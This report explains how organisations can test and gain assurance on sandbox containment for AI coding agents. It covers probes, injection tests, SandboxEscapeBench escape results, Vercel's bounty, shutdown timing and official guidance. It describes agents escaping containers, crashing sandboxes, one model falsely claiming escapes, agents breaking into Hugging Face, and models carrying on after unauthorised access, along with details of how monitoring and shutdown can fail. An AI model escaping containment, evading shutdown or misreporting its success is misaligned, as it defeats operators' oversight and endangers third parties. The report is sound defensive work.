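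The numbers are a judgement, and a company with more to lose should allow more time. The exceptions in the network claim show why it helps to write claims down. Without those exceptions, an agent that copied the marked text into its patch would refute the claim, even though the patch is supposed to leave the microVM. The company can accept that route because the microVM holds no secrets, but someone has to notice the route and decide whether to accept it.

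### Checking settings and trying forbidden actions

The weakest kind of test compares the running system's settings with those in the claim. A script can confirm the kernel version, look for shared folders and check the proxy's list of destinations against the approved one. The script takes seconds, so it can run before every job. It should also run after every restart, since Docker Sandboxes once lost a network restriction when it restarted.

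A settings check doesn't test whether the intended settings are right. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals with mistakes in writing the policy. If somebody approves a public site where anyone can post, the check will confirm that the proxy allows access to that site.

A harmless probe is a short program that tries to do what the claim forbids, without exploiting any flaw. To test the host claim, it could look for marker files that the company has put on the host and in a neighbouring microVM. To test the network claim, it could contact a server that the company owns but hasn't approved, look up a made-up domain name and request credentials from the cloud machine's internal address. To test the release claim, it could ask the broker to approve a change in a test repository. SandboxEval, a study in Rashidi's survey,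 ran similar probes on a framework for testing AI safety, checking for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

The company should look for evidence at the receiving end, because an error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out. AIR leaked data from Vercel's product through an approved server, and its co-founder told Smalley that "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine".

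The probe should also try a few permitted actions. If the microVM's network is broken, every forbidden connection fails and the sandbox passes whether or not its restrictions work. The probe has to run everywhere the agent can run code. Probes from the shell alone could not have revealed the flaw in Codex's JavaScript environment that the Zero Day Initiative published in April.

### Planting a weakness to check the test

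A test that has never failed may be unable to detect a weakness. To check, the company can run the same tests on deliberately weakened copies of the system. It might add a shared folder to one copy, approve an extra destination in another and leave a fake secret in a log in a third. If every test still passes on a copy, the tests missed its weakness. Giving each copy only one weakness shows which tests detect it.

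Each weakened copy should hold only fake secrets and have no connection to real systems. The company should delete it after the test, because a forgotten copy is an easy target.

This step takes little effort, but companies probably skip it often because it feels like extra work on a system that seems fine. At Cline, testing the exposed token alongside a token known to be valid would have shown that the test could recognise a working credential and that the exposed token still worked.

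### Attacking through the bug report

An injection test sends hostile text and packages to the agent by the same routes a stranger would use. The attackers, whether people or programs, should be able to see what the agent did and revise their text, because measured success rates depend heavily on whether attackers can adapt. The company should count a run as a breach only if a forbidden outcome occurred. If the model follows a stranger's instruction but the network blocks the connection, the model has failed, but the run is not evidence against the claim that the network contains it.

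This test is worth repeating with the model replaced by a simple program that obeys every injected instruction. If the release claim holds with the real model but fails with the program, the claim depended on the model's judgement, which may differ in the next model. The program also costs less to run and gives the same result every time, which makes faults easier to trace.

Rashidi describes a system that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. With a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%. The system's designers note that this result assumes nobody has compromised the checking system, which is what a determined attacker would try next. Rashidi also found that none of the isolation studies in the survey retested its defence with the kind of automated bypass search that defeated most real command denylists. Buyers should therefore expect vendors'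 published results to come from weaker tests than a real attack.

### Attacking a replica

A stronger test lets experts or AI agents attack a replica of the whole deployment, with the same host image, microVM, proxy and broker but fake secrets. The attackers may use real flaws, including any they find during the test. The replica needs its own outer containment, because tests at several laboratories in 2026 affected real companies. Before the attack, the company should run its network probes from outside the sandbox under test, to confirm that an attacker who escapes it still can't reach anything real.

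Vercel's chief technology officer tried a version of this before the bounty, using an openly available model with no safeguards. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine for testing and wrote a program that feeds random data to the kernel to find faults. Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, notes that Firecracker had withstood a similar test only a month before the news of a full escape.

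Human experts and AI agents have different weaknesses as testers, so a company that can afford only one serious test a year should probably use both. Hiring an expert for ten days at $2,000 a day costs $20,000. The expert will get tired, but can follow an odd result for a week. An AI agent can make hundreds of attempts for the same money, though it may refuse or give up. pwn.ai combined the two when it found PwnEscape.

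### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models can escape containers. The researchers, from Oxford and AISI, released its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026. In each task, a model is given a shell in a container, usually as root, and is told to escape. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which confines the model if it gets out. The model succeeds if it submits the secret text stored in a file on the virtual machine.

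The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight are in the container runtime and its settings, and six are in the kernel. Experts rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a security professional would need to complete it. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens each.

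| Model | Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

Large models did well on the easy tasks, which are mostly misconfigurations that a professional would exploit in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about $1. The success rate rose steadily each time the token budget grew by a given factor, so a model that fails on a small budget may still succeed on a larger one.

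The transcripts show why a model can be an unreliable tester. GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget in 92.3% of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 never did. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have made GPT-5.2 worse at agentic work than GPT-5, though giving up early probably explains some of the gap. A clean result from a model that quit after a few minutes is almost no evidence of containment, so the company should record how long the model kept trying. It should also ignore the model's own account of whether it succeeded, since DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed to have escaped in 86.7% of its failed attempts.

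Within about two months, newer models had surpassed these results. Marchand and colleagues tested several of them with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier budget, which may explain some of the gain. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts, including those at levels 4 and 5. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding. The other new models also crashed their sandboxes in about half to two thirds of their failures. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention in a real deployment, but this reasoning holds only if somebody is watching for crashes.

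Because the benchmark uses planted weaknesses, it can't show how often a well-configured sandbox has one. A score of 100% means that a model can exploit these 18 known weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the model can escape from every container. It is even weaker evidence that the model can escape from a microVM, because the benchmark excludes attacks on virtual machines. The benchmark also lacks monitoring and intrusion detection, which would make an attack harder in practice.

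During development, however, models found four routes that the researchers had not intended. Two used default login credentials on the virtual machine, and one used a kernel flaw. The researchers changed the credentials and removed the unneeded kernel features. These unintended routes are the study's best evidence about ordinary sandboxes, because they show that even containment specialists leave holes and that capable models find them.

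For the bug-fixing agent, the benchmark is most useful for choosing a model to test the containment. A model that can't find a planted weakness in a container is unlikely to find an unknown one in a microVM host. The results also support Marchand and colleagues' advice to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default.

### Vercel's bounty

A public bounty pays anyone who breaks the containment. Vercel's ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026 on the bug bounty site HackerOne, with up to $1 million available in total. Researchers could try to escape from a microVM to its host or to another customer's sandbox. They could also try to defeat the network firewall by contacting unapproved destinations, taking data out or obtaining credentials that the firewall adds to requests. Breaking out of the container into the guest kernel earned nothing, because Vercel doesn't treat the container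 as a security boundary.

Vercel's rewards ranged from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $50,000 for one that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Vercel paid only for live demonstrations, explaining that "we need to see the boundary break". Without such a rule, a company can spend most of its time on false reports. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub divided its bounty into a public and a private programme that July. Under Vercel's demonstration rule, though, a researcher who notices a real weakness but can't build an exploit in two weeks has no financial reason to report it.

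PwnEscape was the only critical finding in the final tally. According to pwn.ai's write-up, the firm found the underlying flaw within three days, and Vercel described it as the programme's most important report. pwn.ai also submitted a separate way past the network controls. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) repeats a news report that the critical finding earned $50,000, the maximum.

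Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the finding on 3 October and called it a KVM zero-day. The flaw turned out to be in the host's networking code, so for almost two weeks other companies running microVMs may have been worrying about the wrong component. Vercel did notify other affected providers privately.

The bounty clearly worked, since it found a serious flaw that affected far more companies than Vercel. But finding one critical flaw doesn't show that there were no others. About six weeks after the bounty closed, AIR published a way to leak data through approved servers. That flaw appeared to be longstanding, so it was probably present throughout the bounty, and the bounty's scope included getting data out past the firewall.

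A bounty that produces few findings is also hard to interpret because researchers rarely report failed attempts. One finding would be far more reassuring after 500 serious attempts than after five. The size of the reward affects how many skilled people take part. Pwn2Own Berlin paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws, or about $27,600 each. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists $908,750 for 39 flaws before the last day, which leaves about $48,700 for each of the eight shown on the last day, when targets included the virtual machine software ESXi. Google now offers up to $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control of its cloud (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). A researcher with a method that works on several clouds would have had good reason to take it somewhere other than Vercel.

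The company in the example is too small to run a public bounty but can use one run by its sandbox vendor. It should ask the vendor what was in scope, what it found and when it fixed each flaw. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Vercel promised before its bounty began to publish the results, whatever they were. Its results are therefore more credible than those of a vendor that decides afterwards whether to publish.

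### How much 300 clean trials show

If *n* independent trials each have the same probability *p* of a breach, the chance that all of them stay clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with repeated injections. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, find the *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this limit, *n* clean trials in a row would have been unlikely.

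| Clean trials | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

So 300 trials without a breach support a breach rate below 1%. One breach in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, but it also disproves the claim of containment, so the company should fix the hole and restart the count from zero.

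Even a 1% breach rate would give the company a 91% chance of at least one breach in a year if it receives 20 hostile bug reports a month. To support a claim of fewer than one breach in ten years, or 2,400 hostile reports, it would need about 7,200 trials without a breach. At $1 each, as in many of the SandboxEscapeBench runs, these would cost an affordable $7,200. Ten microVMs running ten-minute trials around the clock would finish in five days.

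The main difficulty is meeting the assumptions. If the 300 trials consist of ten attacks repeated 30 times, and the sandbox responds the same way each time, the company has effectively run only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%.

An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption that *p* stays the same. Suppose the sandbox has a hole that one blind attempt in 10,000 would find. The sandbox would pass 300 blind trials without a breach 97% of the time. But an attacker who finds the hole once, perhaps on a replica of their own, can keep using it, which raises *p* from 0.01% to almost 100%. The trials correctly measured the risk from blind attempts, but not the risk from an attacker who already knows about the hole.

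A stronger model has the same effect. The first models that Marchand and colleagues tested never solved a task at levels 4 or 5, and testers could not have predicted Mythos Preview's result by running more trials with those models and budgets. Testers may also lack access to the strongest attackers. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model to find the 948 flaws. The company should therefore record "no breach in 300 attempts by this model with this budget" and leave out the percentage when the claim is about attackers.

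The formula works well for failures that nobody causes on purpose. A race between two start-up scripts might leave the network rules unloaded once in 200 starts, and nobody is adapting to make that happen more often. Starting 300 microVMs and probing each one would have about a 78% chance of revealing it. The formula also limits how much the tests themselves could be missing. Tests that catch ten out of ten planted weaknesses could still miss up to about a quarter of weaknesses of that kind.

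### Timing detection and shutdown

"We monitor the agents and can shut them down" is as vague as "the agent is sandboxed". The company could replace it with a claim that if code in a microVM tries to contact an unapproved address, the job and everything it started will stop within five minutes, on any day and at any hour. A test can then measure each part of the delay:

time to stop = time to raise an alert + time to decide + time to carry out the order

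OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a good claim because timing a halt could refute it. However, it covers only the last part of the delay between an alert and a stop. On 19 July, OpenAI first tried to stop the test runs more than five and a half hours after an alert, so even an instant halt would have saved almost no time without a faster decision.

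Stopping the model's output also might not stop programs the agent has already started. A program that makes ten requests a second can make 350 in 35 seconds. A full shutdown has to end those programs, close their connections and cancel the job's credentials. If the attacker may control the host, the shutdown order has to take effect outside the host, for example at the proxy.

To measure when containment takes effect, the tester starts a harmless program in the microVM that sends the time to a permitted test server every second, then triggers the alarm. The last message to arrive shows when the job actually lost its connection. Another program can try to use the job's test credential every second through a separate machine to show when it stops working.

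The company should sometimes start the drill at night or on a weekend without warning the staff on duty, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend. It should report the slowest result as well as the average. If 30 drills all finish in time, the company can conclude only that fewer than about 10% would be late, and 30 surprise drills would annoy the staff. It is more practical to run the automatic part hundreds of times on the replica and involve people once a month.

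The company can avoid waiting for a decision by letting the alarm stop the job automatically. This suits the bug-fixing agent because its jobs are easy to repeat. If the alarm wrongly stopped 1% of 200 daily jobs, the company would rerun two ten-minute jobs a day. This rule would be much harder to accept for an agent that updates customers' accounts, because a sudden stop could leave a change half finished.

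Crashes can warn of an escape attempt, but many companies probably ignore them. In SandboxEscapeBench, agents that crashed their sandboxes did so early, at a median of 11% of the way through the transcript. Test suites also crash for innocent reasons, so stopping all work after each crash would be excessive. But the company could keep a copy of the microVM's logs and look more closely if several jobs crash on the same day.

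### Changes that call for a new test

A test result applies to the configuration that the company tested. Some changes affect only one claim, so the company doesn't have to repeat every test after every change.

| Change | Claims affected | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel, Firecracker version or virtual machine settings | Host, and network if the host enforces the rules | Settings check and probes on the first updated hosts; a replica attack if the code that handles guests' data has changed much |
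| Model or harness, including any fallback model | Release | Adaptive injection tests; for a new harness, also the obedient program |
| New tool, plugin or host service | All three, until the company knows what the tool can reach | Probes from inside the tool, with one planted weakness |
| Network rule or broker permission | Network and release | Probes of permitted and forbidden actions, with evidence from the receiving end |
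| Alarm, logging or on-call arrangements | Detection and shutdown | A timed drill |

A company that installs a new kernel every week would have to repeat the host probes each time, so the probes have to be automated. Replica attacks cost too much to run weekly. One every few months seems reasonable, with an extra one after a major redesign or when a much stronger model becomes available to attackers.

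Small changes are easy to overlook because people may not think of them as changes to the sandbox. For example, a developer who adds an approved destination to fix a failing build has changed the network claim. The company could keep its network rules and harness settings in a repository and have every edit automatically start the matching tests, so that developers don't have to remember to run them.

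Other changes happen outside the company. A model provider may update a model without changing its name, and the owner of an approved server may install software that forwards requests in a new way. Neither change would trigger tests that run when the company's repository is edited, so the probes and a small set of injection tests should also run on a fixed schedule.

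## What evidence should an organisation require before an agent goes live?

Before an agent goes live, an organisation should have evidence that it could accept the damage if the model followed injected instructions and the sandbox then failed. No authority has said how much evidence is enough. The official guidance of 2026 describes good practice but sets no numerical threshold for deployment, and suppliers' documents mostly cover narrower questions. The organisation therefore has to set its own limits and record how its evidence meets them.

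### What six security agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six security agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), named here after the Australian co-author, the agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs.
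- Design and configuration risks include weak separation between agents and permissions that the system checks only once, at start-up.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted, and agents that an attacker manipulates.
- Structural risks arise because agents, tools and outside components depend on each other, so a fault in one can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell which component caused an action.

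One of the agencies' scenarios combines several of these. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and acts through the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking these actions.

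The agencies' firmest advice is that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest asking whether the task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. But they don't define low risk, and the bug-fixing agent is hard to classify because it runs strangers' code but can only propose a patch. The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce", which suggests that cutting permissions can make a deployment low-risk. A stricter reader could reply that an agent that obeys strangers shouldn't work on a library with thousands of users. Both readings are defensible, so the company should record which one it uses.

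The agencies recommend countering prompt injection with filters, validation of everything the agent reads and a clear order of priority among instructions. They expect input controls to "partially mitigate" common risks, which fits the measured results. For isolation, they recommend separating high-risk agents from other systems and preventing agents from writing to logs. They don't discuss kernels or choose between containers and microVMs, so a company could run its agent in an ordinary container beside its release jobs and argue that it had followed the advice.

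The agencies admit that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", so a published pass mark would make little sense. They recommend giving an agent little access at first, expanding it in stages, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back.

### Where NIST stands

US federal agencies apply the security controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to their systems, and many companies adopt them by choice. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. When NIST updated the list on 20 October 2026, the only overlay text it offered was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. A company that wants to apply NIST's controls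 to agents still has to select them itself.

Despite the title, these documents also cover ordinary AI systems, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Other work is also at an early stage. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. The classification should help companies describe threats in the same terms. NIST staff are writing a series on how agents should prove their identity, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). OODA Loop's *NIST agentic AI initiative looks to get handle on security* describes a wider NIST project to encourage industry-led standards for agents.

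The most concrete official guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies recommend using single-use infrastructure, limiting network access to a strict list of destinations behind a monitored gateway, and having both people and AI attack the controls before use. They also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

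The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take, and they count an injected instruction as an instruction. Deleting a folder is therefore a control incident if the agent does it on its own initiative, but not if it is following an instruction injected through a bug report, because the injection is then the primary cause. The company may need days to find out which happened, so it should log both kinds of incident together and classify them later.

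### Which texts bind anyone

| Text | Whom it binds | Measurable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and partners | Nobody; the agencies also disclaim liability for losses from relying on it | None |
| Key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Nobody | None among the technical controls |
| Agent overlays from NIST | Nobody, as they are only proposals | None yet |
| CISA's patching directive | US civilian federal agencies | 3, 14 or 60 days for flaws that get a deadline |
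| California's Unfair Competition Law | Businesses operating in California | None for containment; a court decides what is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent |

These texts contain only one number that an organisation could use to decide whether a host is ready. It concerns patching and isn't binding on private companies. Contracts and industry rules may add duties, but none of these texts sets a test that a company could show its sandbox has passed.

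### California's case against OpenAI

General law still applies when no specific standard exists. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, misled the public about both, and broke its own internal policies. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

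According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties for the two defendants would total only $400,000. Counting misled users instead could make the total far higher, but OpenAI is probably more worried about the court orders and the claim on profits.

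OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. The state's allegations are unproven and concern a developer's tests rather than a customer's deployment.

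They are still relevant to a company that tells its customers its agent runs "in a secure sandbox". California is treating OpenAI's public assurances as statements that evidence can contradict. A company that calls its sandbox secure should be able to show what it had tested by the day it said so.

### What suppliers' documents show

An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working system for managing security in a stated part of a business. A SOC 2 Type II report goes further, because an accounting firm tests whether listed controls operated over several months. Both help a customer check that a supplier follows its own rules, but those rules may be weak. If a supplier's policy allows 30 days to patch a kernel, the supplier can pass the audit with every host vulnerable for 29 days. The customer should check the patching deadline in the policy and confirm that the audit covered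 the sandbox product.

Penetration-test summaries vary in scope. "No critical findings" is weak evidence that an agent can't escape its sandbox if the testers spent eight of ten days on the supplier's website and never ran code in a sandbox. The customer should ask what access the testers started with, which versions they attacked and whether they retested the fixes.

A bounty shows that outsiders had a reason to look for flaws, limited by its scope and the size of its reward. A bounty that produced a serious finding can be better evidence than one that didn't, provided that the supplier publishes the repair dates, because it shows that capable people took part and that the supplier can act on a report. Vercel's bounty uncovered PwnEscape but missed a leak that AIR soon reported.

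System cards help a customer choose a model, but they report how the model performed in its developer's harness, against attacks the developer chose. They can't cover the customer's own tools and permissions.

If a supplier advertises a mathematical proof, the customer should ask which layer it covers. For example, *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a design in which the layer that decides which actions an agent may take is formally verified. The sandbox, host kernel and hardware beneath it are only audited, so the proof would not have covered PwnEscape.

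*AI Sandboxes* (2026) argues that sandbox mechanisms can establish that code is isolated, but that other claims, such as that the agent can't publish a bad release, need further evidence. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's Gemini reportedly stopped after gaining unauthorised access, while Anthropic's models sometimes carried on. In both cases a misconfigured environment had reportedly made the access possible, so the model's supplier and the environment's operator each held only part of the evidence.

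### Questions for a sandbox provider

| Question | What a good answer contains | An answer that should worry the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Which kernels do your hosts and guests run, and how quickly do you patch them? | Running versions; average and slowest times over the past year, counted to the last restart and including saved microVMs | "We patch regularly", or a median alone |
| Who else runs code on our host? | The maximum number of customers per host, how the provider checks new accounts, and the price of a dedicated host | "Every customer is fully isolated" |
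| What enforces our network rules? | A component outside the guest, with a second one outside the host; how it handles name lookups and certificates; the date of the last test, with evidence from the receiving end | Rules that run inside the sandbox |
| Did Copy Fail, Januscape or PwnEscape affect you? | Yes or no for each, with the reason, the dates of mitigation and last restart, and how far back the logs go | "We have no evidence of any impact" |
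| How fast can you stop our jobs, and when will you tell us about an incident? | Measured stopping times, a notice period in hours and a contact who answers at night | A stop button that nobody has timed |

A provider might answer that PwnEscape affected it, that every host had a mitigation a day after disclosure, and that the last host restarted into a fixed kernel on the sixth day. This is better evidence than a flat denial, because the customer can compare the dates with the public record. A provider that reports "no evidence of any impact" could have searched complete logs or kept no logs at all.

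Whether other customers share the host matters because an attacker on a public platform can rent a sandbox and attack the host from there, without having to fool anyone's agent. Suppose one host in 1,000 has such a tenant and the company's 200 daily jobs land on random hosts. The chance that at least one job shares a host with an attacker on a given day is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The attacker still needs a working sandbox escape, but a dedicated host removes this route.

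Some providers will refuse to name their kernel versions because the information could help attackers. That is a fair reason not to publish the versions on a website, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a customer who asks in confidence. If the provider still refuses, the customer should record the missing answer as a gap in the evidence. A company that runs its own hosts, like the one in the example, should be able to answer the same questions about itself.

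### Who is responsible for what

No official text divides responsibility in detail. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the duties of model developers, deployers and users as future work. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners divides responsibility roughly, addressing design advice mainly to developers and advice on running agents to vendors and operators.

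It seems reasonable to hold the model provider responsible for the accuracy of its published tests, for the detectors it runs and for warning customers before it changes a model or its fallback. The sandbox provider would be responsible for the host kernel, for keeping customers separate from one another and for enforcing the rules they set. The customer would be responsible for deciding what those rules permit, what the agent reads, which credentials it can use and who reviews its work.

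Under this division, the sandbox provider was responsible for PwnEscape, and the customer would be responsible for an overly broad list of allowed destinations. Responsibility for the leak that AIR found is harder to assign, because the data left through a server that the customer had good reason to approve. Responsibility for guest kernels is also often unclear, because the provider may supply the image while the customer decides when to update it.

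The contract should name one party that operates each control and one that tests it. Anthropic and Irregular had no shared understanding of whether their test environment was online, and nobody checked.

A supplier can also be responsible for a control without bearing the full loss when it fails. Many service contracts cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. Under such a cap, if the company pays $500 a month, it could recover at most $6,000 after a malicious release, even if it lost far more.

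### An assurance case for the bug-fixing agent

Suppose the company has made the changes discussed so far, with the agent on its own host and the credential broker on another machine. The company now wants to accept bug reports from the public, and its top claim is:

*While the recorded configuration is in force, no stranger's text or code, and no mistake by the agent, can put harmful code into a release or expose a company secret.*

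The argument is that every path from the agent to those harms runs through the host, the network, the broker or the patch, and that at least one sub-claim covers each path. The case assumes that the model obeys every injected instruction, so it doesn't depend on a published attack success rate. The results below are invented to show what an honest case might look like.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap |
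|---|---|---|
| Code with root in a microVM can't affect the host or another job | Settings check before every job; 300 clean probe runs; a ten-day attack on a replica found no escape | The attackers didn't have the strongest current model, and the host may have unknown flaws |
| An attacker who controls the host can't reach release systems or read secrets | Probes run as root on the host; network rules on a separate device | The broker would accept requests from a hijacked host on behalf of every running job |
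| Data leaves only in the patch or in prompts to the model provider | Testers sent a marked text by 12 other routes, and none of it arrived | The testers may have missed a route |
| Reviewers stop harmful patches | Reviewers rejected 17 of 20 harmful patches that testers had mixed in with real ones | Three got through |
| An alarm stops a job within five minutes, at any hour | 300 of 300 automatic stops met the limit; a daytime drill that needed a person took four minutes | The same drill at night took 50 minutes |

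The first gap is uncomfortable but tolerable, because the second sub-claim limits what an attacker could gain from an escape. The broker's gap is also small for this agent, since all its jobs read the same public repository. That gap would be larger if the agent had access to private code.

The fourth gap defeats the top claim. The reviewers missed 15% of harmful patches in only 20 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 34% at 95% confidence. If one harmful patch reaches review each month, a 15% miss rate gives an 86% chance that at least one enters the code within a year. Another month of attacks on the microVM would not reduce this risk, even if a security team might prefer that work to testing its colleagues.

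A planted patch that passes review could end up in a real release, so the testers should keep a list of every planted patch and block each one before anyone merges it.

### Why the layers' failure rates can't be multiplied

A second reviewer helps only if they catch some of the harmful patches that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 15% of harmful patches and their misses are independent, 2.25% will get past both. But, as with two injection checks, the rate stays at 15% if both miss the same patches. The company can measure the combined rate by giving both reviewers the same set of planted harmful patches.

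The same problem affects the whole case. Multiplying failure rates is correct only if one layer's failure doesn't make the next layer's failure more likely, but there are two common reasons why it does.

One flaw can defeat several layers of defence. If the host enforces the network rules, an attacker who takes over the host's kernel gets past both the microVM and the rules.

One skilled attacker can also defeat several layers that share no components. Suppose nine attackers in ten are weak and get past each of three layers 1% of the time, while the tenth is strong and gets past each layer 60% of the time. The average failure rate of each layer is:

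0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.9%

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.069³, or about 0.03%. The true rate at which attackers get through all three is:

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.6³ ≈ 2.2%

That is about 66 times as high, even though the layers fail independently against any particular attacker. The averages don't show that nearly all the risk comes from the strong attacker.

Without evidence that the layers fail independently, an organisation can safely assume only that their combined failure rate is no higher than that of the strongest layer, because an attack that gets through every layer must get through that one. The other layers usually lower the rate further, and listing what the layers share shows where they might not.

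| Shared component | What can fail with it | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | The microVM boundary, network rules on the host, and logs stored there | Keep a second set of rules and a copy of the logs on another machine, preferably with a different operating system |
| One family of models | The agent, the injection detector and an AI code reviewer | Use a detector from another developer, though some attacks transfer |
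| One administrator account | Network rules, broker permissions and the shutdown system | Require a second person for any change to the agent's limits |
| One reviewer | The check on patches and the check on changes to the agent's rules | Assign different people |

### Approve, reduce or refuse

Someone who would have to deal with any damage, such as the head of the team that publishes releases, should decide whether the agent goes live. The agent's developers can write the case for going live but shouldn't approve it.

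The company should refuse the original deployment, which puts the agent on the build machine beside the release credentials. One kernel flaw would defeat every layer that matters, and no plausible amount of testing could make up for that. The company can reconsider once the agent has moved off that machine. By contrast, half a page of evidence is enough to approve an agent that summarises public web pages and holds no credentials.

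The bug-fixing agent on its own host falls between these, and the company should approve it with reduced permissions for 90 days. The patch service rejects any change to build scripts, release settings or the list of dependencies. Two people review each patch without seeing each other's verdict. The agent works only during office hours until a night drill meets the five-minute limit. These restrictions don't make the top claim true, so the company also has to narrow it to the claim that the agent can't change how releases are built or expose a secret. The company accepts in writing that a harmful patch to ordinary code may occasionally pass review.

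If the two reviewers together miss none of 60 new planted patches, their miss rate is probably below 5%, and the company could let the agent edit the list of dependencies. Build scripts should stay off limits, because even a 5% miss rate is too high for code that runs beside the release credentials.

Events such as a forbidden outcome on the live system, or a relevant kernel flaw left open past the company's patching deadline, should pause the agent at once. Changes such as a new model, a new tool or access to private code should reopen the decision to go live before they take effect. A supplier's incident report should also reopen it. Before restarting a paused agent, the team has to show that it fixed the cause. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about in July and restarted, and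 its agents were back online within two days.

### Whether the case becomes paperwork

Engineers have good reason to distrust assurance cases. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, a close relative of the assurance case, which had taken a great deal of time and money to prepare. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An assurance case for an agent could fail in the same way if a team that wants to launch merely fills in a template's box for each control.

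The best protection against a case becoming paperwork is to require results that could have stopped the launch. In the worked case, three missed patches and one slow night drill changed what the agent may do. If a company approves ten agents in a year and no case changes a permission, its cases are probably paperwork, though its agents could be unusually safe. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* applies a similar standard to its proposed framework, calling for it to be revised or rejected if it doesn't reduce unauthorised actions and containment time while keeping evaluations useful.

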